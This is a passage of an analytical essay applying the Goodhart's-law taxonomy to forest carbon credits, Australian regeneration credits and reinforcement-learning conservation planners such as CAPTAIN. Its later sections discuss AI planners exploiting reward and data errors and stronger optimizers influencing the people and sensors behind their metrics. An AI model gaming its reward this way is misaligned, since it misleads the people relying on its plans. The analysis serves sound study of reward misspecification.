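Choosing projects by lottery would have removed only part of this error. REDD+ projects, like nature reserves, tend to be located where the risk of clearing is low. A lottery would have brought in more threatened forests, where a high baseline is closer to the truth, but the selected projects would still have chosen their own reference areas and models.

The reference areas were easier to reach than the projects and had less forest. Project 958 in Peru used land just outside its boundary as its reference area, but the average journey to a healthcare facility, a proxy for access to markets, took 13.8 hours from the reference area and 25.5 hours from the project. At the start, forest covered 78% of the reference area and 95% of the project.

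Choosing among models can create a large error even if every model is unbiased. Suppose a forest would lose 0.5% of its area a year without a project and loses 0.4% with one. A developer tries four approved methods of forecasting the loss without the project and uses the highest forecast. Each method is right on average, with independent normal errors that have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The highest forecast averages about 0.7%, so the project gets credit for saving 0.3% a year when it really saves 0.1%. This is the optimizer's curse, applied to forecasts rather than business options. The credit is three times the real saving because the real saving is small compared with the errors.

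It is harder to tell whether the baselines were accurate within their original range. Past clearing in an accessible, partly cleared district may well predict future clearing there. Developers applied the baselines to more remote and more heavily forested land, which suggests that the failure was partly extremal. Comparing each forecast with later clearing in the reference area would be a direct check, but the projects rarely published those figures.

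The causal element is clearer. Credits equal the baseline minus the observed loss, so a project can earn more by protecting trees or by raising the baseline, which does nothing for the forest. This matches Manheim and Garrabrant's diagram in which someone sets the metric directly.

Some error would have remained even if nobody gained from it, since an impartial analyst might also have picked the land next to Project 958. But honest errors should not be so heavily skewed in one direction. Swinfield and colleagues found that, for most projects, another approved method or different settings could have given a more credible figure. Developers and certifiers both had a financial reason to prefer larger figures.

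First-generation over-crediting therefore looks mainly adversarial, and it came from selecting favourable estimates and raising baselines. Swinfield and colleagues don't use these categories, and their evidence shows the direction of the choices but not the intentions behind them. A developer who tried several methods may have sincerely believed the highest estimate.

### What the industry disputes

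In *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) criticized one of the six evaluations, a study led by Thales West that covered 24 projects. Several of the critics worked for Space Intelligence, an Edinburgh mapping company, and one sat on an advisory group at Verra, the standards body that certified the projects. West co-wrote the 2026 synthesis.

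Their first complaint concerns satellite maps. Suppose a map detects a share D of real clearing and wrongly marks a share F of standing forest as cleared. If the shares are the same inside and outside a project, then:

measured saving = (D − F) × real saving

In drier parts of sub-Saharan Africa, Mitchard and colleagues put D at 0.19 and F at 0.08, so the map would show 11% of what a project had saved. In the wet tropics, the figures are 0.83 and 0.002, so the map would show 83%. Even if all six evaluations had the wet-tropics error, correcting it would lower the overall ratio only from 10.7 to about 8.9.

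Swinfield and colleagues compared maps in 36 project areas. The European Union's map of moist tropical forest, which three of the six evaluations used, showed median clearing of 0.26% a year, while the projects' own maps showed 0.17%. The difference was no longer significant when they used a broader definition of forest and counted only lasting losses. In both comparisons, the EU map did not systematically miss clearing that appeared on the projects' maps. This makes map error a poor explanation for over-crediting in general, though it doesn't show that the different map West's team used is accurate in dry African woodland.

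The critics had a stronger case against the comparison sites. For one rainforest project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, three of West's four comparison sites were in savanna woodland. Mitchard and colleagues found that 24 of 30 comparisons failed at least one of two standard checks, and that dropping a single filter reversed the result for seven projects. They suggested matching small pixels of forest instead. Two of the six evaluations used that method and also found over-crediting.

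The critics also found two calculation errors in West's study. By their own account, correcting both raises the share of credits that delivered real carbon benefits from 6.1% to only 9.8%.

The standards body Verra objected in *Response to new West et al. study in Science magazine* (2023) that 24 projects were too few to judge the rest. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 52 projects in 12 countries. It found greater benefits than earlier studies had, but only 19% of projects met their reported targets, and the evidence supported 13.2% of the credits.

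### Could hidden threats explain the gap?

Verra also raises the serious objection that such studies miss causes of deforestation specific to each project. If developers chose forests under threats that don't appear in any dataset, such as a dispute over who owned the land, then the similar-looking forests used for comparison would have been at less risk of clearing. The studies would then underestimate how much clearing the projects prevented.

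Researchers can't measure an unobserved cause, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to explain a result. Statisticians once used this reasoning against the suggestion that a genetic tendency explained both smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had nine times the lung cancer risk of other people, so the tendency would have had to be at least nine times as common among smokers.

In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to 23 projects. Their benchmark was accessibility, the strongest known influence on both where projects are and where people clear forest. They also estimated savings in a way that favoured the projects.

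| Strength of the hidden cause, compared with accessibility | Projects whose claims it could reconcile with the estimates | Projects still over-credited |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden cause | 5 | 18 |
| Equally strong | 10 | 13 |
| Twice as strong | 15 | 8 |
| Three times as strong | 17 | 6 |

Local threats could thus justify some projects' claims, but a cause two or three times as strong as accessibility would be remarkable, and Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues know of no candidate. The test could give a different result if causes interact or have non-linear effects, and it doesn't cover other modelling mistakes. Four researchers worked on both this paper and the synthesis by Swinfield and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent, although Tang's team reached a similar overall conclusion.

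Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues put the ratio of claimed to real savings at 3.9, far below the synthesis's 10.7. The 23 projects in their study claimed to have saved about 123,099 hectares in their first five years, while the study estimated 31,822. The difference in samples probably explains much of the gap between the ratios. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues included only projects in mostly undisturbed moist forest for which they could find good matches, while the synthesis covered 44 projects and averaged several evaluations, often over longer periods. A ratio of totals also depends heavily on a few large projects, and two projects accounted for almost half of the claimed savings in the smaller sample. The synthesis's ratio is 4.0 without the nine largest issuers, but its similarity to 3.9 may be partly a coincidence.

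### Baselines for whole countries and states

Under newer rules, developers no longer choose the reference area or make the forecast. Both VM0048, Verra's replacement method, and ART TREES, a standard for governments, start from the average rate of past deforestation across a whole jurisdiction, such as a country or province. Data providers with no direct stake in the credits do the analysis. VM0048 then uses a risk map to divide the expected clearing across the jurisdiction, and each project receives the share for its area.

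*Fewer credits, more credibility* applied VM0048 retrospectively to projects in Colombia. The new baselines were 80% lower on average, and the resulting estimates of avoided deforestation were close to independent ones. The credit-rating firm Calyx Global estimates in *VM0048 after two years* that 15 established Brazilian projects would earn about 40% fewer credits. This improvement fits the adversarial diagnosis, but the new rules both removed the developers' choices and brought in neutral analysts, so we can't tell which change mattered more.

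Joining is still voluntary. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), which sets quality standards for credits, approved the new methods in 2024. Four of its current or former experts objected publicly in Oeko-Institut's *The ICVCM approval of three REDD methodologies presents risks to the integrity*. They compared deforestation between 2017 and 2022 with the average for 2007 to 2016 in 54 tropical countries. Uganda's later rate was 23% of its earlier average, and Cameroon's was 213%. A baseline based on Uganda's past deforestation would have given credit for a large fall, whatever caused it.

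Verra replies that too many credits in one area cancel out too few in another. Suppose two provinces each lost 1,000 hectares of forest a year in the past, but without any scheme North would now lose 600 and South 1,400. If both join and each saves 500 hectares, North loses 100 and gets credit for 900, while South loses 900 and gets credit for 100. The total credit of 1,000 hectares equals the total saving. But if only North joins, the scheme credits 900 hectares for a saving of 500. If both join and neither saves anything, North still gets credit for 400, and nothing offsets it unless the scheme makes a deduction for South's excess loss.

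The answer to the lottery question is therefore a clearer yes than it was for the old projects. Swinfield and colleagues say that random enrolment would not create a systematic bias, but that joining when deforestation is about to fall would create one. The experts add that this could happen without deliberate gaming, because a jurisdiction with an inflated baseline can cover its costs more easily and is more likely to stay in the market.

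The ICVCM accepts in *Observations in Relation to Category Assessment REDD+/JREDD* (2024) that using past averages gives too many credits where deforestation is already falling. It approved the methods partly because it found no systemic decline in deforestation in tropical countries for reasons unrelated to forest policy or carbon payments. But this finding doesn't rule out declines caused by forest policy that credits did not influence. For example, a government may crack down on illegal clearing because an election changed its priorities. Verra says that politics has caused large swings in deforestation in Brazil.

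Developers may also have information that the risk map lacks. The council's example is a plot that the map rates as high-risk although the government already plans to protect it. The council expects the cost of setting up a project to discourage developers from exploiting such plots, and updated baselines to erode the advantage. Both seem likely to help, but a developer could still profit during the first baseline period. Swinfield and colleagues add that a jurisdiction might let clearing rise before it joins to raise its own baseline, which would be a cobra effect.

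ICVCM (2026) uses similar reasoning for forest growth, arguing that if a jurisdiction's forests take up more carbon than their long-term average, the jurisdiction's own actions caused the difference. An unusually wet decade could also raise uptake above the average.

### Regrowing forest in dry Australia

A dispute over Australia's human-induced regeneration credits centres on rain. Landholders earn the credits for letting native forest grow back, mostly by reducing grazing by livestock and feral animals. According to *Non-compliance and under-performance in Australian human-induced regeneration projects*, by Macintosh, Evans and colleagues, 465 projects covered 42 million hectares in mid-2024 and had received almost 44 million credits.

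Those credits come from a government model, not from measurements of the trees. The model assumes that the land starts with little woody growth and moves along a fixed curve towards the most it could support. On this curve, under average conditions, growth above ground reaches about 9% of the maximum after ten years and 20% after fifteen. The credits therefore accumulate with time unless a periodic check stops them. One way to pass the check is to show canopy over at least 7.5% of every 100-hectare cell at year five, or 10% of every 10-hectare cell at year ten.

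An earlier study by Macintosh and several of the same colleagues compared credited land in 182 projects with three-kilometre-wide strips outside their boundaries. Forest expanded by an area equal to 3.6% of the credited land, but sparser tree cover shrank, so the combined gain was only 0.8% of that land. Cover inside the projects rose and fell with cover outside, both before and after the projects began. The researchers concluded that factors other than the projects, most likely rainfall, caused most of the change. Projects where tree cover fell or hardly changed had earned 22.9 million of the 27.4 million credits.

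Moore, O'Reilly-Nugent and colleagues, in *National-scale datasets systematically underestimate vegetation recovery in Australian carbon farming projects*, reject that conclusion. They say the national satellite maps miss regrowth and the neighbouring strips are not valid controls. They all earn money from running or monitoring such projects, but the regulator's reviewer agrees with them about the maps. Brack (2026), in *Gateway Regeneration Checks for Human Induced Regeneration projects*, used independent auditors' ground measurements. Where the main national map showed no woody cover, the auditors found average canopy cover of 12% to 14%, depending on the state. The regulator had assumed 2.5% for such land.

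Brack has now reviewed 95 projects and concludes that forest cover is increasing in their credited areas. All had already passed their checks, some after dropping land that was growing too slowly. In the latest ten, these cuts averaged 5% of the credited area. The remaining land will therefore look somewhat better than the land originally enrolled, but cuts this small can't explain the whole increase.

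Brack and Macintosh could both be largely right, because they ask different questions. Brack checks whether trees are growing on credited land but does not estimate what would have grown there anyway. If rain thickened the trees both inside and outside a project's boundary, the project could pass every check without having had any effect.

Poor maps weaken the comparison with neighbouring land. A map that misses regrowth equally on both sides of a project boundary will shrink the measured difference between them without reversing it, by the same arithmetic that Mitchard and colleagues used for clearing. But a map as inaccurate as this one could shrink a real effect until it was hard to detect. The study of 182 projects is therefore better evidence against very large effects than against modest ones. Auditors could settle much of the argument by measuring trees on both sides of project boundaries.

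### Is rainfall an ignored additional cause?

Manheim and Garrabrant use the phrase "ignored additional cause" for a metric that depends on several things, only some of which relate to the goal. For canopy cover, the idea looks like this:

change in cover = growth due to the project + growth due to rain + measurement error

Suppose cover rises by six percentage points on credited land and by five on similar land next door. If rain caused the five-point rise, the project added only one point, but a check of the credited land alone would record all six.

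The type of failure depends on how rainfall varies. If it varied independently between projects, it would be extra noise, and choosing the projects with the most growth would cause a regressional failure. But a run of wet years affects a whole region, so the errors don't cancel across projects, and enrolling landholders by lottery would not remove them. Manheim and Garrabrant treat an extra cause that doesn't match the assumed error as model insufficiency, a form of extremal failure. If the cause has a non-linear effect, as a drought that kills trees might, they call it a change of regime.

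Rainfall therefore fits the description for the canopy checks, although the regulator no longer ignores it entirely. Brack reports that the regulator now routinely looks at rainfall records, partly to interpret the deaths of short-lived shrubs in dry periods. The records help it recognise drought damage, but to subtract growth that rain would have caused anyway, it would need to compare the projects with land outside them.

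The modelled credits have a different problem. The growth curve assumes cleared land, but Macintosh and colleagues point out that most projects are in dry rangelands that were never comprehensively cleared. Existing trees there already compete for water, so the curve could fail in these rangelands even if it works well on cleared land. This looks like an extremal failure. The search for cheap credits probably contributed, since landholders give up little profit by enrolling such land.

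A landholder who enrols land and reduces grazing can also earn credits even if the trees don't respond, because the modelled carbon grows anyway, at least until the next check. But removing the profit motive would not eliminate all of the error, because an honest landholder who enrolled before a wet decade would still see trees grow and attribute the growth to the project rather than to the rain.

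The degree of gaming is in dispute. Macintosh and colleagues examined 116 projects and concluded that most did not comply with key rules, while a 2023 review led by Australia's former Chief Scientist found the method sound. Stricter enforcement would help if Macintosh and colleagues are right, but it would not separate the effect of a fence from that of rain.

### Objections to the four categories

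The Australian case has adversarial, causal and extremal elements, which is a reason to ask whether the categories are well drawn. The online essay *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that "adversarial" is too broad and that it classifies failures by who is involved, while the other categories describe what happens to the numbers. Manheim replied that every failure involving several parties is also one of the single-party failures, brought about by conflicting aims or poor coordination.

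That reply makes the category more useful, because "adversarial" can then describe why a failure happened while the other terms describe how. In the first REDD+ projects, a developer who picked the highest of several honest forecasts caused an adversarial failure of the regressional kind, while one who deliberately raised a baseline caused one of the causal kind. Publishing every forecast would help with the first developer, but perhaps not with the second, who might inflate them all.

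The essay also argues that regressional failure isn't an example of Goodhart's law. Very tall people are better at basketball on average, though the tallest person is rarely the best player. Choosing players by height gives an imperfect team, but height still predicts skill as well as it did before, so the regularity hasn't collapsed. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which adopts the four categories, describes regressional failure as the easiest to beat, since a Bayesian adjustment can correct for it.

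*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives mathematical support for this doubt. It analyses the same goal-plus-error model as Manheim and Garrabrant, and finds only a very weak form of the law if the errors are normally distributed. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, the highest scores can occur at lower values of the goal. In that case, regressional failure fits even the strictest reading of Goodhart's sentence.

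Whether the mild version deserves the name matters less for carbon credits than for basketball. A coach who picks a tall but mediocre player soon finds out, but a company can buy a credit, emit a real tonne of carbon dioxide, and never learn that the baseline was too high. That makes "regressional" worth keeping as a category, as long as nobody takes it to mean that the metric has stopped working.

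It is harder to justify using "adversarial" so broadly. The term covers both the REDD+ developer who chose a favourable reference area and the government that joins because it expects deforestation to fall, although the new rules prevent the first practice and still allow the second.

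## What AI planners of ecosystems are told to maximise

A REDD+ developer could make money by choosing a favourable baseline. A computer program that plans nature reserves does not profit from its choices, but it can compare far more options than a developer can, and people supply all the numbers it uses. Some of these programs now use reinforcement learning, learning by trial and error to take actions that earn a high numerical reward. One is CAPTAIN (Conservation Area Prioritization Through Artificial INtelligence), which a team led by the computational biologist Daniele Silvestro introduced in 2022.

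### How a reinforcement-learning planner works

To train a planner like this, researchers need a map, a set of permitted actions, a simulator, a reward and a training loop. The current version of CAPTAIN chooses which degraded land to restore. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026) trained it on invented species and then applied it to the Atlantic Forest of eastern South America (*Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*).

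For each grid cell on the map, CAPTAIN receives 16 numbers, including how badly people have disturbed the land, what restoring it would cost, how much carbon it could regain and how many species in each extinction-risk category live there.

On real land, most of these numbers are proxies. For the Atlantic Forest, the researchers used climate data and past records to predict where about 3,800 kinds of tree and shrub could live. They scored disturbance by land cover, with 0 for forest and grassland, 0.3 for regrown forest, 0.7 for farmland and 1 for towns. They estimated cost by rescaling travel time to the nearest town, elevation and the value of local crops to between 0 and 1, then averaging the three. They took extinction risk from the Red List and gave each species without an assessment a random category, weighted by how common each category was among assessed species.

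CAPTAIN's only action is to restore cells. At each step, it scores every cell and restores those with the highest scores. In the training runs, it restored 100 cells at a time for 30 steps. This covered about 30% of the land, a figure modelled on the global target of having 30% of degraded ecosystems under restoration by 2030. The number of restored cells is another proxy, because in the model all disturbance disappears from a cell as soon as CAPTAIN picks it. Real sites can fall far short of that, as the plantations in Kangra show.

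The simulator then works out how each species fares in each cell:

next population = population × (1 − sensitivity × disturbance) × growth rate + arrivals from other cells

A species' population in a cell can't exceed the number that the cell could hold in its natural state. Suppose a cell could hold 60 trees of one species and has 50, with a sensitivity of 0.8, disturbance of 0.5, a growth rate of 1.5 and two arrivals. Disturbance kills 40%, the remaining 30 increase to 45, and the arrivals bring the total to 47. If CAPTAIN restores the cell, disturbance kills none and the population reaches the limit of 60.

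Measured sensitivities and growth rates were missing or incomplete for the Atlantic Forest, so the researchers drew them at random, giving large trees the highest sensitivities and shrubs the fastest average growth. They ran the planner 30 times, with new draws each time. When the reward covered only biodiversity and cost, the chosen areas overlapped by 74% between runs, so roughly a quarter of the plan depended on the random values.

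The reward is where the researchers state what they want:

reward = carbon weight × carbon score + biodiversity weight × biodiversity score + cost weight × cost score

They choose the weights, and different weights lead to different plans. For the biodiversity score, CAPTAIN calculates the share of each species' individuals that live in restored cells, and the most threatened species count the most. Having 30% of a Critically Endangered species' individuals in restored cells adds 0.159 to the score, while the same share of a Least Concern species adds 0.0025.

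That share is a proxy for the species' prospects, but it can rise while the species declines. Suppose 300 of a species' 1,000 individuals live in restored cells. If the other 700 die, the share rises from 30% to 100%. This probably mattered little in the published runs, because populations outside the restored cells started in balance and CAPTAIN can only remove disturbance. It would matter more in a simulation where climate change was killing trees outside the restored cells.

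CAPTAIN scores cells using a neural network with roughly 60 adjustable numbers, which is tiny by the standards of modern AI. The training loop changes those numbers slightly at random, runs whole simulations in parallel to measure each variant's reward, and shifts the numbers towards the better variants. It repeats these steps 5,000 times.

In the University of Gothenburg's *AI can help preserve biodiversity*, Silvestro calls the training environment "an artificial world". Training reinforces whatever earns reward there, whether or not it would help a real forest.

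### The same planner with different rewards

The original CAPTAIN had a limited budget to buy and protect land in a simulated landscape as human disturbance spread and the climate changed. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2022), in *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence*, first rewarded it for the number of species that survived. With a full survey of the landscape at every step, it protected 26% more species on average than a planner that bought land at random. It still protected 24.9% more than the random planner when the surveys contained the kinds of error that volunteers make.

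The researchers then changed the reward to the amount of land protected. CAPTAIN protected 27.6% more cells than random buying did, by picking the cheapest, but 13.6% more species died out. Species losses varied so much across the 250 simulations that the increase was not statistically significant. Still, CAPTAIN no longer had the advantage over random buying that it had when the reward was species survival. In CAPTAIN, land generally costs more where people disturb it more, so the cheapest cells tend to be under the least pressure.

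A reward based on the commercial value of species, such as the price of their timber, gave an intermediate result because the planner gave up many cheap species to save a few valuable ones. It reduced species losses by 10.9% compared with random buying.

Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2025), in *The 30 by 30 biodiversity commitment and financial disclosure*, point out that governments could most easily meet the global 30% target by protecting the cheapest areas. They simulated choosing areas to protect or restore under various metrics. Planning restoration with CAPTAIN substantially improved the predicted results on a wide range of biodiversity metrics. Planning with the simple metrics that companies often use to disclose their effects on nature can bring significantly smaller benefits.

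Checking a plan against many metrics is a better test than checking it only against the one it maximised. But the simulator produces all of these metrics, so its errors could affect all of them.

### Who marks the planner's work

The 2022 paper also compared CAPTAIN with the older program Marxan. When both programs bought all their land at once, CAPTAIN's choices led to 9.2% fewer species losses on average. But CAPTAIN had trained in simulations like those used in the test, while Marxan normally looks for the cheapest way to meet a fixed target.

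A test on real maps of 1,517 tree species in Madagascar avoided that problem. The goal was to protect at least 10% of every species' range using no more than 10% of the country. CAPTAIN met it in 68% of runs and Marxan in at most 2%. This is good evidence that CAPTAIN covers mapped ranges efficiently, but the test did not measure whether the trees would survive or whether they still grow everywhere the maps show them.

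The 2026 version links the plan more closely to its assessment. The simulator updates each species' extinction risk as restoration proceeds. Risk falls by one category when the species occupies restored cells equal to 10% of its natural range, by two at 25%, by three at 50% and by four at 80%. It rises again if the species' overall range shrinks. A Critically Endangered tree can therefore drop to Vulnerable once it occupies restored cells equal to a quarter of its natural range.

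Silvestro and colleagues call these rules "inspired by" the Red List's. When they rewarded CAPTAIN for biodiversity and low cost in the Atlantic Forest, at most one of about 420 species stayed in the two highest-risk categories. This mostly means that CAPTAIN found a set of cells that overlaps the range of nearly every high-risk species. Botanists reassessing the same trees would also want evidence of how the populations were doing.

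Without restoration, the simulated forest stays exactly as it is, so the researchers also use its starting state as the baseline for comparison. A real forest might keep shrinking, in which case they would underestimate the benefit of restoration, or it might regrow without help, as some of Australia's credited land may have done after rain.

*Beyond Expected Value* (Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues, 2026) applied the latest software to 583 species in the seas around New Zealand. The main inputs are habitat maps for today and for one future climate, and each species' Red List category. The planner chooses which cells of sea to protect, up to 17,000 of them. Without protection, 72 species ended the simulation in the two highest-risk categories. When the planner chose 50 cells at a time, five to seven species ended in those categories, depending on the training method. One of the methods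 concentrated on the worst simulated outcomes.

Quintero Ossa and colleagues describe these counts as the model's own projections and make no claim about how quickly real Red List assessments would change. The steps in the simulation don't correspond to years, so nobody could check the projections against real dates.

### Adding people's preferences to the reward

None of these rewards includes what local people think of a plan. *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues) proposes a second reward that CAPTAIN would learn from residents, with an adjustable weight relative to the biological one. Residents could choose between two plans, mark places such as sacred sites and hunting grounds on a map, or answer surveys in their own words. Software would turn each kind of answer into numbers, and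 the planner would revise its proposal until people were satisfied with it.

The researchers have not yet tried this with communities. They suggest first testing the software on language models that play officials and residents. These tests would serve only to calibrate the software, because such models represent Indigenous knowledge poorly.

One difficulty is that residents disagree. Averaging their scores can sacrifice a minority, so the proposal is to choose the plan that is best for whichever group it serves worst. Suppose three groups score three plans out of ten:

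| Plan | Fishers | Farmers | Herders | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 1 | 6.3 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 3 |

An average would select plan A, which the herders hate. The proposed rule selects plan B.

The rule protects the herders, but it also gives them a reason to exaggerate. If they score plan B at 2 instead of 5, the planner selects plan C, which they like much more. That would be an adversarial failure. Such tactics should be less effective if the plans are discussed publicly, as the researchers intend, because fishers and farmers could object to plan C.

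### A planner for the shore of Lake Malawi

Lake Malawi has more than 1,000 species of cichlid fish that live nowhere else, and farming, tree felling and unplanned building are putting pressure on the land around it. *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin* (Yao, 2026) describes a planner trained to rearrange land use in a 25 by 25 kilometre square on the western shore. Water covers 45% of the square, crops 25%, rangeland 20%, buildings 8% and trees only 0.3%.

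The planner works on patches of 2,500 hectares. Each action changes the use of up to five hectares, and the planner may take 500 actions, enough to convert the whole patch once. It can't alter water or wetland, or put new crops or buildings beside water.

The reward is the increase in the patch's total value, which has an ecological part and a spatial part. The ecological part uses estimates of ecosystem services, the benefits that people get from each kind of land, such as food, clean water and recreation:

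| Land use | Assumed value (dollars per hectare per year) | Normalised value in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Crops, with the regenerative farming increase | 332 | 0.29 |
| Built area | 295 | 0.26 |
| Crops, base value | 246 | 0.22 |
| Trees | 238 | 0.21 |
| Rangeland | 184 | 0.16 |
| Bare ground | 0 | 0.00 |

The relative values come from global averages. Yao scaled them to fit a study of a wetland in southern Malawi, then normalised them by, in effect, dividing each one by the highest, which belongs to wetland. This cancelled out the local scaling factor, so the scaling had no effect on the reward.

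The spatial part gives bonuses for keeping crops, buildings and trees in continuous blocks, and for trees beside water. It also has a penalty for crops and buildings next to water. Yao compared three versions of the reward:

| Reward | Crop value | Main result | Yao's rating of ecological realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land value only | 0.22 | Built area expanded aggressively | Low |
| Land value and spatial terms | 0.22 | Mixed changes, with buildings in clusters | High |
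| Land value and spatial terms | 0.29 | Cropland replaced rangeland and bare ground | High |

The first result follows because the ecological part is a sum of each land use's area multiplied by its value. Converting a cell of rangeland to built area therefore adds 0.26 − 0.16 = 0.10, however many cells have already been converted. Without the spatial terms and with crops at their base value, the highest-scoring plan converts everything to built area, the most valuable use, except where the rule about water forbids it.

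Yao presents the full version, in the last row, as a success and a promising proof of concept. It improves on the first by clustering new buildings instead of letting them sprawl, and by replacing some of the existing farms and buildings beside the water with trees. But the spatial terms don't change the land values, and they also favour crops, since the bonus for continuous cropland has four times the weight of the bonus for continuous forest.

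The switch from buildings to crops depends on Yao's decision to raise the value of crops by 35% to represent regenerative farming, which aims to restore soil and water. An increase of 20% would have been enough to put crops above built area. When options are this close, a modest error in the estimates can decide which one ranks higher, as in the optimizer's curse.

Yao also tested the full version on 24 patches, and it increased the total value of every one. The planner had been trained to increase this total, so the test shows that training worked but not that the land would be better off. A simple rule that always took the most rewarding next step did even better on all 24 patches. Yao suspects this is partly because the trained planner received no information about where the water was.

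The program stops if the land's total evapotranspiration, the water that returns to the air from soil and plants, falls by more than a set limit. This safeguard could have blocked some harmful plans, but Yao set the limit at 100%, so it could never block any.

### What kind of failure is this?

The main error looks like an extremal case of Goodhart's law, though Yao doesn't discuss the law. The values are averages for existing land, and the planner applies them to wholesale conversion. A town's parks and gardens may be worth a lot to the people who live there. If the planner turned all the rangeland in the square into built area, the built area would grow to about three and a half times its present size, but there is no reason to expect the number of people using it to grow as much. Rangeland is worth 62% as much as built area, so the conversion would lose value if the new built area provided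 less than 62% of the average benefit.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is model insufficiency, because the model uses a constant value per hectare when that value probably falls as the area grows. To fix this, Yao would need to estimate how the value of another hectare changes as the planner adds more, and how much more valuable rangeland becomes when little is left. Better measurements of existing towns would not solve the problem.

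The higher crop value assumes regenerative farming, but the planner cannot change how anyone farms. It can get the higher value by assigning land to crops, even if farmers go on ploughing and spraying as usual.

### What planners inherit

These planners inherit many of the weaknesses of the metrics that people already use:

| What the planner inherits | Example | Likely type of failure |
|---|---|---|
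| Species maps | A map shows a tree in places where it no longer grows | Regressional |
| Value coefficients | New towns count as much per hectare as existing ones | Extremal |
| Baselines | The model assumes that a forest never changes without restoration | Extremal, if the real forest is shrinking or regrowing |
| Category labels | Any land labelled "crops" counts as regenerative farming | Causal |

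AI planners do not inherit a developer's wish to sell credits. CAPTAIN gains nothing from making a forest look more threatened than it is, and it cannot choose a baseline. But it will exploit an error in its data whenever doing so raises its reward, even if nobody profits.

Silvestro and colleagues suggest using CAPTAIN to help set the price of biodiversity credits, and in their simulations a project earns one credit for each species that leaves the threatened categories. If a real market issued credits based on such forecasts, sellers would have a financial motive to supply maps and cost figures that make their projects look better. Four of the eight researchers co-founded Captain Technologies, so they have a stake in the software's success.

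For now, these tools only advise the people who manage ecosystems. Silvestro and colleagues wrote in 2022 that AI should not replace human judgment. Quintero Ossa and colleagues say that CAPTAIN should inform decision-makers, who also have to deal with law, politics and local people. Yao calls the Malawi planner a tool for analysing scenarios.

Human reviewers are most likely to catch a bad plan when it looks wrong. Yao recognised the urban sprawl as unrealistic, and a local official probably would have too. A map showing more cropland near a lake where people already farm looks ordinary, so a reviewer is much less likely to ask where the extra 35% came from.

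## Which failures grow as the optimizer gets stronger

Today's ecosystem planners are weak optimizers. CAPTAIN scores land with about 60 adjustable numbers, and a simple rule outscored the trained planner at Lake Malawi. A stronger program with the same reward would earn higher scores, but whether it left the land better or worse off would depend on what is wrong with the reward and what makes the program stronger.

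An optimizer can be stronger in at least four ways. It may compare more options, predict their results more accurately, have wider power to act, or be more skilled at influencing the people and sensors that produce its metric. An optimizer can have one of these strengths without the others. For example, reserve-planning software compares far more options than a minister could, but it can only recommend one, while the minister may be able to put their choice into law.

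| Failure | More options compared | Better prediction | Wider power to act | Influence over people or sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Larger shortfall; real harm if errors are heavy-tailed | Milder | Little change | Little change |
| Extremal | Worse | Milder, if the predictions hold in new conditions | Worse | Little change |
| Causal | Worse, if the options include interventions | Milder if the optimizer pursues the goal, worse if it pursues the metric | Worse | Worse |
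| Adversarial | Worse | Helps whichever side predicts better | Worse | Much worse |

*These ratings are judgements, and most of the evidence behind them comes from outside ecology.*

### Heavy-tailed errors

When errors are normally distributed, a manager who compares more sites gets better sites, even though the scores rise faster than the quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* examines what happens under other error distributions as selection becomes stricter, assuming that the error is independent of the goal.

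The result depends on how common very large errors are. If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential distribution, which is light-tailed, the goal's value rises to a plateau and stays there however hard the optimizer searches. If the error follows a power law, which is heavy-tailed, the goal's value first rises and then falls back to the average for randomly chosen sites.

Suppose sites range evenly in true quality from 0 to 100 points, and the error has a standard deviation of 20 points in both cases.

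| Sites selected | Average true quality with exponential error | Average true quality with power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 50 |
| Top half of scores | 72 | 74 |
| Top 10% | 81 | 87 |
| Top 1% | 81 | 71 |
| Top 0.1% | 81 | 60 |
| Top 0.01% | 81 | 54 |

*The power law here has an exponent of 3.5.*

A manager who selected the top 10% of sites would prefer the heavy-tailed metric and see no sign that it would fail under stricter selection. If two sites differ by 10 points in quality, the worse one needs an error 10 points larger to reach the same score. With exponential error, an error above 50 is 1.65 times as likely as one above 60, and the ratio is the same for 500 and 510, so the better site keeps its advantage however high the cut-off. With power-law error, the ratio falls from 1.58 for 50 and 60 to 1.05 for 500 and 510, so quality has almost no influence on which sites pass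 a very high cut-off.

The paper offers a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If the metric and the goal have a correlation of 0.9 across all options, choosing fewer than the top 49% can backfire, and safely choosing the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. This seems too strict as a general guide. The correlation in the table is 0.82, so under the rule choosing fewer than the top 69% could backfire, yet the top 10% is the best group shown.

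Real benefits can have a heavy tail too. If the largest benefits are more extreme than the largest errors, the highest scores mostly reflect real benefits, and searching harder works very well. A few sites may be so valuable that they would score highly despite any plausible error.

In conservation, the error often depends on the goal. A forest that nobody threatens has little real saving to offer but plenty of room for an exaggerated baseline. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, therefore drop the assumption of independence. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed and linked, each extra point of score changes the expected goal by:

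(variance of G + covariance of G and error) ÷ variance of M

This is always positive if the goal varies more than the error. Harder selection then still raises the goal, although the correlation among the top scores shrinks towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign". Without that condition, even light-tailed errors can do harm. Suppose the goal has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5 because the largest overestimates tend to occur at the worst sites. M then has a variance of 2, and each extra point of score lowers the expected goal by a quarter of a point.

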